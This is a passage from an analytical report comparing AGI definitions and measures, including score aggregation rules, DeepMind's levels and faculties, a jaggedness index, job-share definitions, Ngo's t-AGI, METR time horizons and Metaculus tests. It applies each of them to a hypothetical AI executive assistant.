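| p = −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Fourati's combined score | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Fourati does not simply use the minimum, because it ignores every improvement except one in the weakest ability. The harmonic mean has a similar problem, since it can fall almost to zero for a system with many real strengths. The combined score is a compromise, the average value of M_p as p runs from −1 to 1:

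combined score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.) A score of zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is therefore 16% even though its memory score is zero, and that 16% depends on which tiny number is used.

The combined score is also extremely sensitive to changes in an ability score near zero. If the example assistant's memory fell from 0.10 to 0, its ordinary average would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its combined score would halve, from 0.66 to about 0.33. It is hard to believe that losing the little memory it had would make the assistant half as general. Fourati simulates a version of GPT-5 with a memory score of 30% and takes the large gain in its combined score as a sign that modest improvements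 to the weakest abilities matter disproportionately. But the formula guarantees a large gain, whatever the extra memory lets the system do.

Fourati offers some outside evidence. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to its 7%. Different benchmarks would have supported different numbers, though, and Fourati's own appendix gives GPT-5.1 a score of 88% on a test of scientific knowledge. The combined score has probably also stopped matching ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-6 gets 95%. A system with no long-term memory and perfect scores on everything else would get a combined score of only about 38%, so the two measures can agree for GPT-6 only if it is much better than GPT-5 at storing memories.

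This dispute matters less than it seems from the numbers. *A Definition of AGI* requires 100%, and no ability can earn more than its 10 points, so a system must get full marks on every ability. At that threshold, all the rules give the same result, and strong abilities can't make up for a weak one. They can do so only when people use the score to measure progress or set a lower threshold. At 95%, for example, a system could qualify with half marks for memory and full marks on everything else.

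The paper also agrees with much of Fourati's criticism. It warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total. Neither the example assistant nor the system that scores 0.80 on everything would count as AGI under either approach.

### Equal weights and the number of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* gives the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but says other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights affects an uneven system's score. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the example assistant's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. An employer could choose weights to suit the job, but the result would then measure fitness for that job more than generality.

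The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly, though most executives would value planning more in an assistant.

The number of abilities matters too, and it matters more under strict rules. McGrew's earlier list treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but *A Definition of AGI* splits them. Suppose an examiner merged them again by averaging the example assistant's 0.10 for storage with its 0.95 for retrieval:

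| Rule | Ten abilities | Nine abilities, with memory merged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The assistant's minimum score has tripled even though the assistant hasn't changed. A strict rule therefore depends more than an ordinary average does on a good argument for dividing up the mind in one particular way.

GPT-5 got 6 points out of 10 for hearing because it transcribed speech perfectly and spoke fairly well, but it got nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart. A geometric mean of these parts brings its hearing score close to zero, which Fourati sees as evidence that the original score was inflated. But an executive who needs minutes of a board meeting would still value an assistant that transcribes every word correctly, even if it has no sense of rhythm.

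Jolakoski and colleagues measured how much the treatment of memory affects the overall score. They sorted GPT-5's scores into two groups, reasoning and acquired knowledge, and found that the combined score was 54% of the human baseline. Leaving out both long-term memory abilities raised the combined score to 72%, while adding vision and hearing to either group changed it by no more than three percentage points.

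### People with one severe impairment

A strict rule can also give strange results for people. A completely blind woman who would get full marks on the other nine abilities would average 90%, or somewhat less in practice because several of those abilities include visual tests. Her minimum would be zero and her combined score about 38%, well below the example assistant's 66%, yet hardly anyone would say that she has less general intelligence than the assistant.

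Fourati answers that extreme imbalance between abilities in people goes with functional impairment, not with high general intelligence. But an impairment such as blindness can prevent someone from doing certain things without making her less intelligent. Memory is a harder case. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery in 1953, lost almost all his ability to form new long-term memories but still scored normally on intelligence tests. He needed care for the rest of his life and could not have managed anyone's diary. A memory score near zero would correctly predict that he could not do the job, but it would be wrong to conclude that he had no general intelligence.

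A defender of strict rules could reply that the rules should cover only essential abilities. They would then have to leave out vision, because blind people do without it, and the example assistant's 0.30 for visual reasoning would no longer count against it. Molaison's case suggests that the rules might have to leave out memory storage too, although he had learned a great deal before his operation. A language model is in a rather similar position, because it stops learning when its training ends.

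*A Definition of AGI* avoids some of these problems by comparing AI with an idealised person. Its 100% score represents a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree. This standard is clearer, but many people would not meet it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to human-level standards in general, because people differ so much that there is no agreed person to compare a machine with and no agreed way to add up that person's abilities.

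### Whether a human test works on a machine

The list of abilities comes from patterns in people's test scores, and AI may not share those patterns. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to reason well, but a machine with a large vocabulary may not. A test can also measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind, but a language model usually still has the whole list in its context window.

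*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts that the human theory helps make a set of tests varied, but argues that this doesn't show AI has the same structure of abilities as people. It cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it was reversed. Google DeepMind, which lists its own set of faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also expects that some human abilities will not matter for machines and that machines will have others that people lack.

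In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether AI models' scores on different tests are correlated, as people's are. In people, a single general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across tests. Among 19 language models with results on the same five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90%. On this evidence, AI models fit the idea of general intelligence better than people do.

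This is partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last figure comes from four models, so the decline may not be real. The five benchmarks also cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. They leave out vision and long-term memory, the example assistant's two weak abilities, so a strong general factor across them does little to predict either.

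Fourati defends strict rules about compensation partly by pointing out that human abilities depend on one another, so weak working memory, for instance, can hold back reasoning. In AI, a severe weakness need not hold back every other ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories but got full marks for mathematics.

How much a weakness matters depends on the task. The example assistant needs no long-term memory to translate a letter, so its poor memory should hardly count there. But to look after an investor whom the executive has known for twelve years, it has to remember what he was promised and what annoyed him, and good grammar will not make up for forgetting. An ordinary average is therefore a better measure for the translation, while something close to the lowest of the ten scores is better for the work with the investor. An executive assistant does both kinds of work each week, so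 an employer would learn more from the ten separate scores, and from knowing which duties depend on which abilities, than from a single score of 0.80 or 0.66.

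## Google DeepMind's levels and ability profiles

A single score of 0.80 combines how many abilities a system has with how good it is at each. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to separate the two in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a grid. Its rows measure depth, which they call performance, and its two columns distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

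| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
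| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 people in 100. At the competent level and above, those people are adults who already have the skill, so the comparison group for a system's Japanese letters would include only people who can write Japanese. A 2025 revision of the paper renames the virtuoso level "exceptional".

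Most general systems perform at different levels on different tasks. To be rated at a level, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they called it "Emerging AGI". They also list the best language models in the narrow column, as competent systems for essays and simple programs.

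Like Nilsson, Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it could do rather than by whether anyone uses it, because legal and social obstacles can keep people from using a capable system. The example assistant therefore gets credit for being able to do the five duties, but not for the fall in hiring.

### Placing the example assistant

The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. The assistant has the range, but it retains only what it can write down. The general column still fits it better than the narrow column, which is for a clearly scoped set of tasks.

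The assistant's scores then have to be converted to percentiles. A score of 0.95 means it performs slightly below a highly proficient adult, but not how many skilled adults would do better. If more than half of them would, the assistant is only emerging even at its strong abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes broadly the same complaint, that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. The five duties are easier to rate. The assistant does them as well as an experienced human assistant, so it is probably competent at them.

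The word "most" is harder to apply. Morris and colleagues don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Eight abilities out of ten is a clear majority but falls short of 90%, the threshold they use as an example.

Abilities are not tasks, either. Suppose that each task needs three of the ten abilities, chosen at random, and that the assistant fails any task that needs visual reasoning or new long-term memories. The share of tasks it can do is then:

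8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.47

| Abilities that each task needs | Share of tasks the assistant can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 33% |

Real tasks do not combine abilities at random, and plenty of office work needs no vision. But an assistant could pass a test of simple exercises and fail one of realistic projects, with no change in its abilities.

Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill, although they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. If learning is required, the assistant cannot be competent AGI. It is therefore more likely to count as emerging AGI, though a generous examiner who counted abilities could call it competent AGI.

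Whether the assistant counts as general intelligence can depend on which level is required. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean the competent level, which it describes as median human level on most cognitive tasks. This description no longer limits the comparison to skilled adults, so it lowers the bar for specialist work. For example, the median person is easier to outperform at drafting contracts than the median contract drafter.

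The 2023 paper has a separate scale for autonomy, meaning how much of a task people hand over. Its top level is a fully autonomous agent, such as an AI-powered personal assistant, and Morris and colleagues expected this level to need exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Dots do not refute that expectation, since they still need a user's approval to buy anything. This report's example assistant is at least two levels below exceptional AGI, so it would refute the expectation if executives safely let it work without supervision.

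### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call DeepMind's grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. Forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, and the grid's two columns, narrow and general, are little help with that. The paper proposes five levels of generality, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain.

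| Level of generality | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

The example assistant seems to be at G.4, since it is weak in only two of ten areas. However, G.4 requires a system to "successfully operate" across most domains, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify what percentile of human performance counts as success. Their scale makes finer distinctions of breadth than the grid does, but it defines depth of skill less precisely. It puts ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level, although Claude could operate a browser. They record that difference on separate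 scales for autonomy, effects on the world and complexity of goals.

Their objection applies more to the grid's columns than to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level, which is already a matter of degree. It could be written as B(p), the share of tasks on which the system reaches percentile p. If the assistant reached the 50th percentile on 80% of tasks and the 90th on 30%, then B(50) = 0.8 and B(90) = 0.3. Readers would learn more from these two numbers than from "general" or "G.4", and could apply their own idea of "most".

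### Ten faculties and a sample of people

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Morris co-wrote. It builds on the levels and divides general intelligence into ten faculties. The last two in the table are composites that draw on the others.

| Faculty | An example from an assistant's work |
|---|---|
| Perception | Reading a photographed receipt |
| Generation (producing text, speech or actions) | Drafting a letter |
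| Attention | Finding the urgent message among two hundred |
| Learning | Picking up new expenses software |
| Memory | Recalling what an investor was promised |
| Reasoning | Working out which flight leaves time for lunch |
| Metacognition | Knowing when to check before sending |
| Executive functions (planning, self-control, switching tasks) | Organising an offsite meeting |
| Problem solving | Finding another venue after a cancellation |
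| Social cognition | Turning a visitor away without offending him |

Examiners would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tests of each faculty. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of the sample it beats. This comparison differs from the one in the grid. Most people with a high-school education have never taken minutes at a board meeting, so a system could beat the median member of this sample and still be worse than most people who take minutes for a living.

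The paper draws profiles for three hypothetical systems. One has significant weaknesses and falls below the sample's median on at least one faculty. Another beats the median on all ten and is likely to do well in many real settings. The most capable beats the best person in the sample on every faculty, according to the drawing's caption. The main text sets a lower threshold, the 99th percentile, because a sample's maximum is hard to estimate reliably.

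The example assistant most resembles the system with significant weaknesses. Its poor memory would probably lower its scores for both learning and memory, and its poor visual reasoning would affect perception and some problem solving. But the memory faculty also includes knowledge of the world, where the assistant excels. Even a ten-part profile could therefore hide a weakness if examiners averaged the tests within each faculty, because the assistant's knowledge could offset its inability to remember what happened last week.

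According to the paper, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That is much stricter than requiring a level on most tasks. It is also strict by human standards. If the faculties were independent, the chance that a person would be above the median on all ten would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024 ≈ 0.1%

People's abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty. A system that beat the median on every faculty would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

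*A Definition of AGI* treats aids such as the assistant's notes as a way of hiding a weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. It acknowledges that looking facts up can spoil a test of memory. People in the sample should at least have the same tools. The assistant could then use its notes file, but the people would have notebooks, which would raise their scores too.

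### What the social faculty asks of an assistant

Social cognition covers reading social cues such as tone of voice, working out what other people believe and want, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. An executive assistant needs all of these to handle a scheduling dispute between two directors. The ten-ability score gives only two points out of 100 for understanding what other people know, so the AI could miss both and still score 0.95 on most abilities. Its profile therefore does not show whether it would outperform the median person at social cognition, and anyone placing it in the DeepMind framework would have to test that separately.

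When DeepMind announced the framework, it named five abilities for which good tests are most lacking: social cognition, learning, metacognition, attention and executive functions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. These abilities include much of what makes an executive assistant's job hard to write down as rules.

A system could score high on social skills and still be a bad executive assistant. The framework lists persuasion and deception among these skills, while noting that either could be harmful. An assistant may need to deceive an unwelcome caller slightly by saying the executive is busy, but the executive does not want the assistant to deceive her. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats what a system tends to do separately from what it can do, and says that both need testing before deployment.

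### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for how uneven a system is. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the system's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. The result, z, is limited to a range from −3 to 3, so that one extraordinary strength cannot swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results:

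J = √((1/n) Σ (z_i − z̄)²)

Here n is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. An index of 0 means the system differs from people by the same amount, in the same direction, on every task.

Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. Its index is lower, at 0.91, because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and they offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

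Applying the formula to the example assistant requires assumptions, because its profile gives no spread of human scores and the cap at 1 hides its greatest strengths. These estimates assume that the human average is 1 on every ability and use two values for the standard deviation. The last row instead puts all eight strong abilities at the upper limit, as they might be if the tests had no ceiling.

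| Assumption | z for the eight strong abilities | z for visual reasoning | z for new memories | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.15 | −0.33 | −3 | −3 | 1.07 |
| Standard deviation 0.30 | −0.17 | −2.33 | −3 | 1.01 |
| Strong abilities far above people | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2.40 |

The choice of standard deviation hardly affects the index here, but the hidden strengths more than double it. The lower limit also hides improvements. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the assistant's memory could improve from 0.10 to 0.50, which its executive would surely notice, without changing the index.

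The index also doesn't measure generality. A system superb at two abilities and hopeless at eight would score 2.40 too, and one equally hopeless at all ten would score 0. Morris and colleagues intend it as a companion to other measures, and say that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level of AGI. They sometimes describe this as a floor across all skills, which would rule out the example assistant more firmly than the 2023 rule about most tasks did.

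They also suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to work alongside people, who can cover the weak spots, while more even systems may replace workers suddenly once they become cheap enough. This hypothesis has no data behind it. The example assistant would be an exception. They allow that a system might replace workers in one sector if it had the right strengths and its weakest abilities were good enough, perhaps at the competent level. The assistant's memory is well below that level. If its notes really are good enough for the five duties, the minimum ability needed to replace someone depends on the job.

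### The unevenness people notice

Morris and colleagues distinguish the unevenness that benchmarks measure from the unevenness that users perceive. The two can differ because users' requests differ from the test tasks, because the interface makes the system harder to use, or because users don't know how to phrase a request. An executive who only needs letters written and flights booked might find the example assistant completely consistent, while her events manager, who sends it floor plans all day, would find it erratic, and both would be right about their own work. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring perceived unevenness but give no separate formula for it.

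Users also encounter unevenness on a smaller scale than a ten-part profile can show. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly but fail on another that looks almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. For 18 models tested on the easy question families of Kelly and colleagues, the rate of getting at least one of 16 answers right exceeded the rate of getting all 16 right by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. An average score for the whole ability would hide most of this variation.

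*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how far it would go. An executive who fears that her assistant will cancel her afternoon meetings over a vague remark may stop delegating anything delicate. The assistant would then seem less capable than its test scores suggest, and she would learn little about whether her fear was justified.

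### When somebody needs a yes or no

An ability profile is more useful for dividing up work than the label "not AGI", which would not help an office manager decide which tasks to give the example assistant. Its profile suggests giving it the correspondence and having a person handle seating plans and investors who remember past dealings. The manager should still try the assistant on the actual work first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that its tests cannot replace trials in the job, and that researchers still have to show how weaknesses in each faculty affect real tasks.

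Some decisions need a yes or no answer. For example, a software contract might change its terms once the supplier's system is AGI. The two sides could agree on every number in the assistant's profile and still go to court over whether it is AGI. They would have to settle which people to compare it with, what share of tasks is enough, whether learning is required and whether notes count. The levels framework mostly settles the first question but leaves the others largely to the examiner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that no established procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so somebody could revise them just when a decision depends on them.

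The parties can avoid much of this by choosing a rule before they see the results. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten difficult tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Eight is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a system has reached it. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", he gave no threshold, as AGI Society pointed out. On DeepMind's grid, his claim would need to specify a level, since ChatGPT had already qualified as emerging AGI three years earlier.

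## Definitions that count jobs, working time or effects

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do rather than by its abilities: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The example assistant is not very autonomous if its executive insists on approving every booking. It also does its five duties only as well as an experienced assistant, though an employer might count doing the same work faster and more cheaply as outperforming. The word "most" is a bigger obstacle, because one occupation is a tiny part of the economy.

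OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as increasingly about the present. But the idea of measuring AI by the share of human work it can do is still common.

### Counting jobs

One forum proposal counts a system as AGI if it can replace people in more than half of all jobs. A stricter version requires that it can replace people in every job, at a cost that makes replacement worthwhile. In a 2023 dialogue about AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil predicted when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs (those a person can do entirely at a computer), whether or not employers had adopted it.

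The US household survey counted about 161 million people in work in 2024, including 2.1 million secretaries and administrative assistants. The table is based on the assumption that four in ten jobs can be done remotely.

| Rule | Jobs the AI must be able to do | Secretaries and administrative assistants as a share of the jobs counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all jobs | Over 80 million | 1.3% |
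| All jobs | 161 million | 1.3% |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | About 64 million | At most 3.3% |

Executive assistants alone are about 0.15% of workers, or 0.3% if the bureau's larger count is right. Weighting jobs by pay would not change the result, because even if secretaries and administrative assistants earned twice the average wage, they would receive less than 3% of all pay. Their share is smaller if we count occupations instead of workers, since they make up four of the more than 800 occupations on the official US list.

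Critics of the half-of-all-jobs rule object that no human could pass it. A forum commenter disagreed, saying he could do more than half of all jobs with about three weeks' training for each, if he spoke the languages, because so many people work as cashiers or clerks or on assembly lines. Another commenter replied that this might be true if jobs are counted by the number of workers, but not if they are counted by distinct occupation. The first commenter's claim also depends on remembering the training, as a new cashier would, whereas the example assistant would have only its notes.

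### Whether the assistant's skills carry over

A defender of the example assistant could reply that these rules concern what it could do, while the 1.3% figure covers only where firms have used it. To replace an executive assistant, an AI must write well, find information, plan around other people's wishes and use office software. Paralegals, bookkeepers, recruiters and project managers need the same skills. If the AI has those skills, it should be able to do those jobs too, and together they might make up most of the economy's work.

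Some evidence supports this argument. GPT-6 Astra does office work and advanced mathematics, and the best agent now completes 41% of the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the AI would have to go from doing 1.3% of jobs to more than half, and physical work is an obstacle. If four in ten jobs can be done at a computer, an AI that could do all of them would still do less than half of all jobs.

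The charter is more lenient, because it counts valuable work. If computer jobs paid 50% more than other jobs on average, their share of all pay would be:

(0.4 × 1.5) / (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6) = 0.5

An AI that could do every computer job would then be right at the charter's threshold of "most" economically valuable work, so whether it qualified could depend on how OpenAI measured value, for example by pay or profit.

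The example assistant could not do every computer job, though. An interior designer answers mail, arranges visits and claims expenses, all of which the assistant does well, but she also has to know whether a sofa will block a door. A therapist has to remember what a patient said last spring. The assistant might do most of the tasks in both jobs and still be unable to replace either person. Its skills probably carry over best to other clerical work, which is too small a field to satisfy the rule. The Brookings study found 6.1 million workers, most of them clerical, who are both exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt, but they make up less than 4% of the workforce.

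The 99% rule is especially hard for an uneven system to meet, because the system fails if a single weakness rules out more than 1% of remote jobs. Architects, designers and video editors probably hold more than 1% of those jobs, so the assistant's weak visual reasoning would disqualify it.

The example assistant's memory might also keep it from meeting a definition based on remote jobs. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue doubted that AI could soon do 99% of such jobs, because it lacked long-term memory and could not work through a problem by exploring it, as a week-long software project requires. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI much sooner, agreed that it would not arrive without progress on both. But he thought that methods the commenter considered crude workarounds, such as letting a model look up stored text, might become good enough after a few years of tinkering. The example assistant's notes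 are good enough for five duties, far fewer than 99% of remote jobs would involve.

An employer could test whether the AI can do most jobs by drawing jobs at random, in proportion to how many people do them, and giving the AI each one with the usual training. If it succeeded at 12 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 successes out of 100, the range would still be about 50% to 70%. Showing that a system can do "most" jobs therefore takes many trials, unless its success rate is well above half.

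### Ngo's time-limited experts

In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed measuring AI by working time. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. For example, a one-month AGI has to beat most experts who get a month for each task.

| Time t | One of Ngo's examples | An assistant's duty of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object | Noticing that a message is from the chairman |
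| 1 minute | Looking up a fact | Declining a routine invitation |
| 1 hour | Running errands online | Booking a trip to three cities |
| 1 day | Becoming proficient with new software | Switching the office to a new expenses system |
| 1 month | Supervising a large project | Organising an offsite meeting |
| 1 year | Almost everything | Moving the company's headquarters |

Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI because staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles its training, and training it on long tasks takes more computation and time.

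The scale is useful for describing a system with a poor memory, because few one-minute tasks depend on remembering last month, but most month-long projects depend on remembering their first week. The example assistant could plausibly be a one-hour AGI if its strong abilities beat most experts. It is unlikely to be a one-month AGI, because Ngo's examples at that level include becoming proficient in a new field. The scale is much less informative about the assistant's poor visual reasoning, which causes trouble with floor plans in short and long tasks alike.

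Ngo's definition limits how long the experts work on a task but does not specify how much they already know about the people involved. Some of an assistant's hardest work takes only seconds but depends on that knowledge. When two directors quarrel, an assistant with 12 years at the company may need ten seconds to decide which one to telephone first. Another expert assistant who started that morning would do no better with an hour than with ten seconds. The AI in the example could outperform that newcomer and still be much worse than the woman it replaced.

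Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. He also gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat anyone at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. That did not happen, since Claude was still struggling to copy and paste an article in early 2026. But his definition requires success on only most tasks, so a system could fail at this one and still be a ten-minute AGI.

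### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, also measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less. METR gives models many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to their successes and failures. In a simplified form, the curve is:

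P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported in November that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't show that such a model could do an executive assistant's work for three days unsupervised, because the tasks are mostly software tasks and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length.

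The horizon becomes much shorter at the success rates an assistant needs. In February 2026 METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.53, from which the formula gives the last three rows:

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
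| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 98% | 33 seconds |

With the same β, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete one-minute tasks 98% of the time. The last rows are rough, since a few badly designed short tasks could shift them a lot. But they show how a model can have a time horizon of more than a day and still be too unreliable to answer an executive's mail on its own.

The horizons are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but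 that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version tested. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it has reached a particular t on Ngo's scale.

METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task resembles office work, but much of an executive assistant's work also can't be checked against an answer key.

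Cotra's forecasts illustrate the difference between software work and an assistant's job. At the time of the 2023 dialogue, she expected a good agent for booking flights, reserving restaurants and buying simple goods to arrive before AI could do hour-long coding tasks. She later wrote that the coding had come first, and that agents were still useless to her. The launch of Muse and Dots in 2026 has since narrowed the gap.

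### When the jobs change

Some forum writers prefer to ask when AI will become a "drop-in remote worker". One version requires a system to do the jobs of a large share of remote workers, perhaps half or as few as 10%, with the same oversight and background information as a human contractor. The system may need a lot of help with setup but must then work by itself. The example assistant meets these working conditions, but secretaries and administrative assistants are at most 3.3% of remote workers, so it would have to take over other jobs too to reach even the 10% threshold.

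A critic objected that this standard changes as AI improves, just as an assistant's job does. An AI system from late 2025 could have done many of the jobs that clients posted on Upwork in 2022. But most clients now try ChatGPT before they post a job, so the jobs they still post are ones it could not do.

Suppose that clients post 1,000 jobs in 2022, and an AI system becomes able to do 300 of them. Clients stop posting those and keep posting the other 700. A better system can do 140 of these, and the next one can do 112 of the remaining 560. AI can now do 552 of the original 1,000 jobs, but someone who looked only at current postings would see it able to do 30%, 20% and 20% of jobs, and might conclude that it was getting no closer to half.

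The 2023 dialogue avoided this problem by asking about the remote jobs that existed at the time. The person who proposed the drop-in worker accepted the criticism and concluded that replacing 10% of today's jobs requires more capability than replacing 10% of the jobs in 2022. An older list of jobs is better for measuring progress, but a firm that wants to know whether it can stop hiring needs a current one.

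### Fixed tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, needs questions that moderators can settle without arguing about what a job is. Its questions about AGI therefore use fixed lists of tests. One list requires a system to:

- persuade judges in a text conversation that it is human
- score at least 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, which need common sense
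- do as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

A single unified system must pass all the tests, so a bundle of separate programs, one for each test, does not qualify. Drexler's collection of services might resemble such a bundle.

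The example assistant would probably pass the conversation and the pronoun questions but fail the game, which requires it to understand a screen and learn from many hours of play. Its mathematics may be good enough for the SAT, but if its developers trained it on much of the web, it has almost certainly seen more than ten exams, which would disqualify it.

A stricter list also requires building a model Ferrari from written instructions, so an AI without a robot body could fail no matter how well it did an office job. The list's author later called this definition out of date and proposed another question based on a two-hour conversation with expert judges. Half the judges would have to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

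Fixed tests do not become harder as AI takes over jobs, which makes them useful for forecasting. But developers can train for them, as for any benchmark. One forum commenter pointed out that people who answered Metaculus's question on "weak AGI" were really forecasting when its specific criteria would be met.

### AI that transforms science

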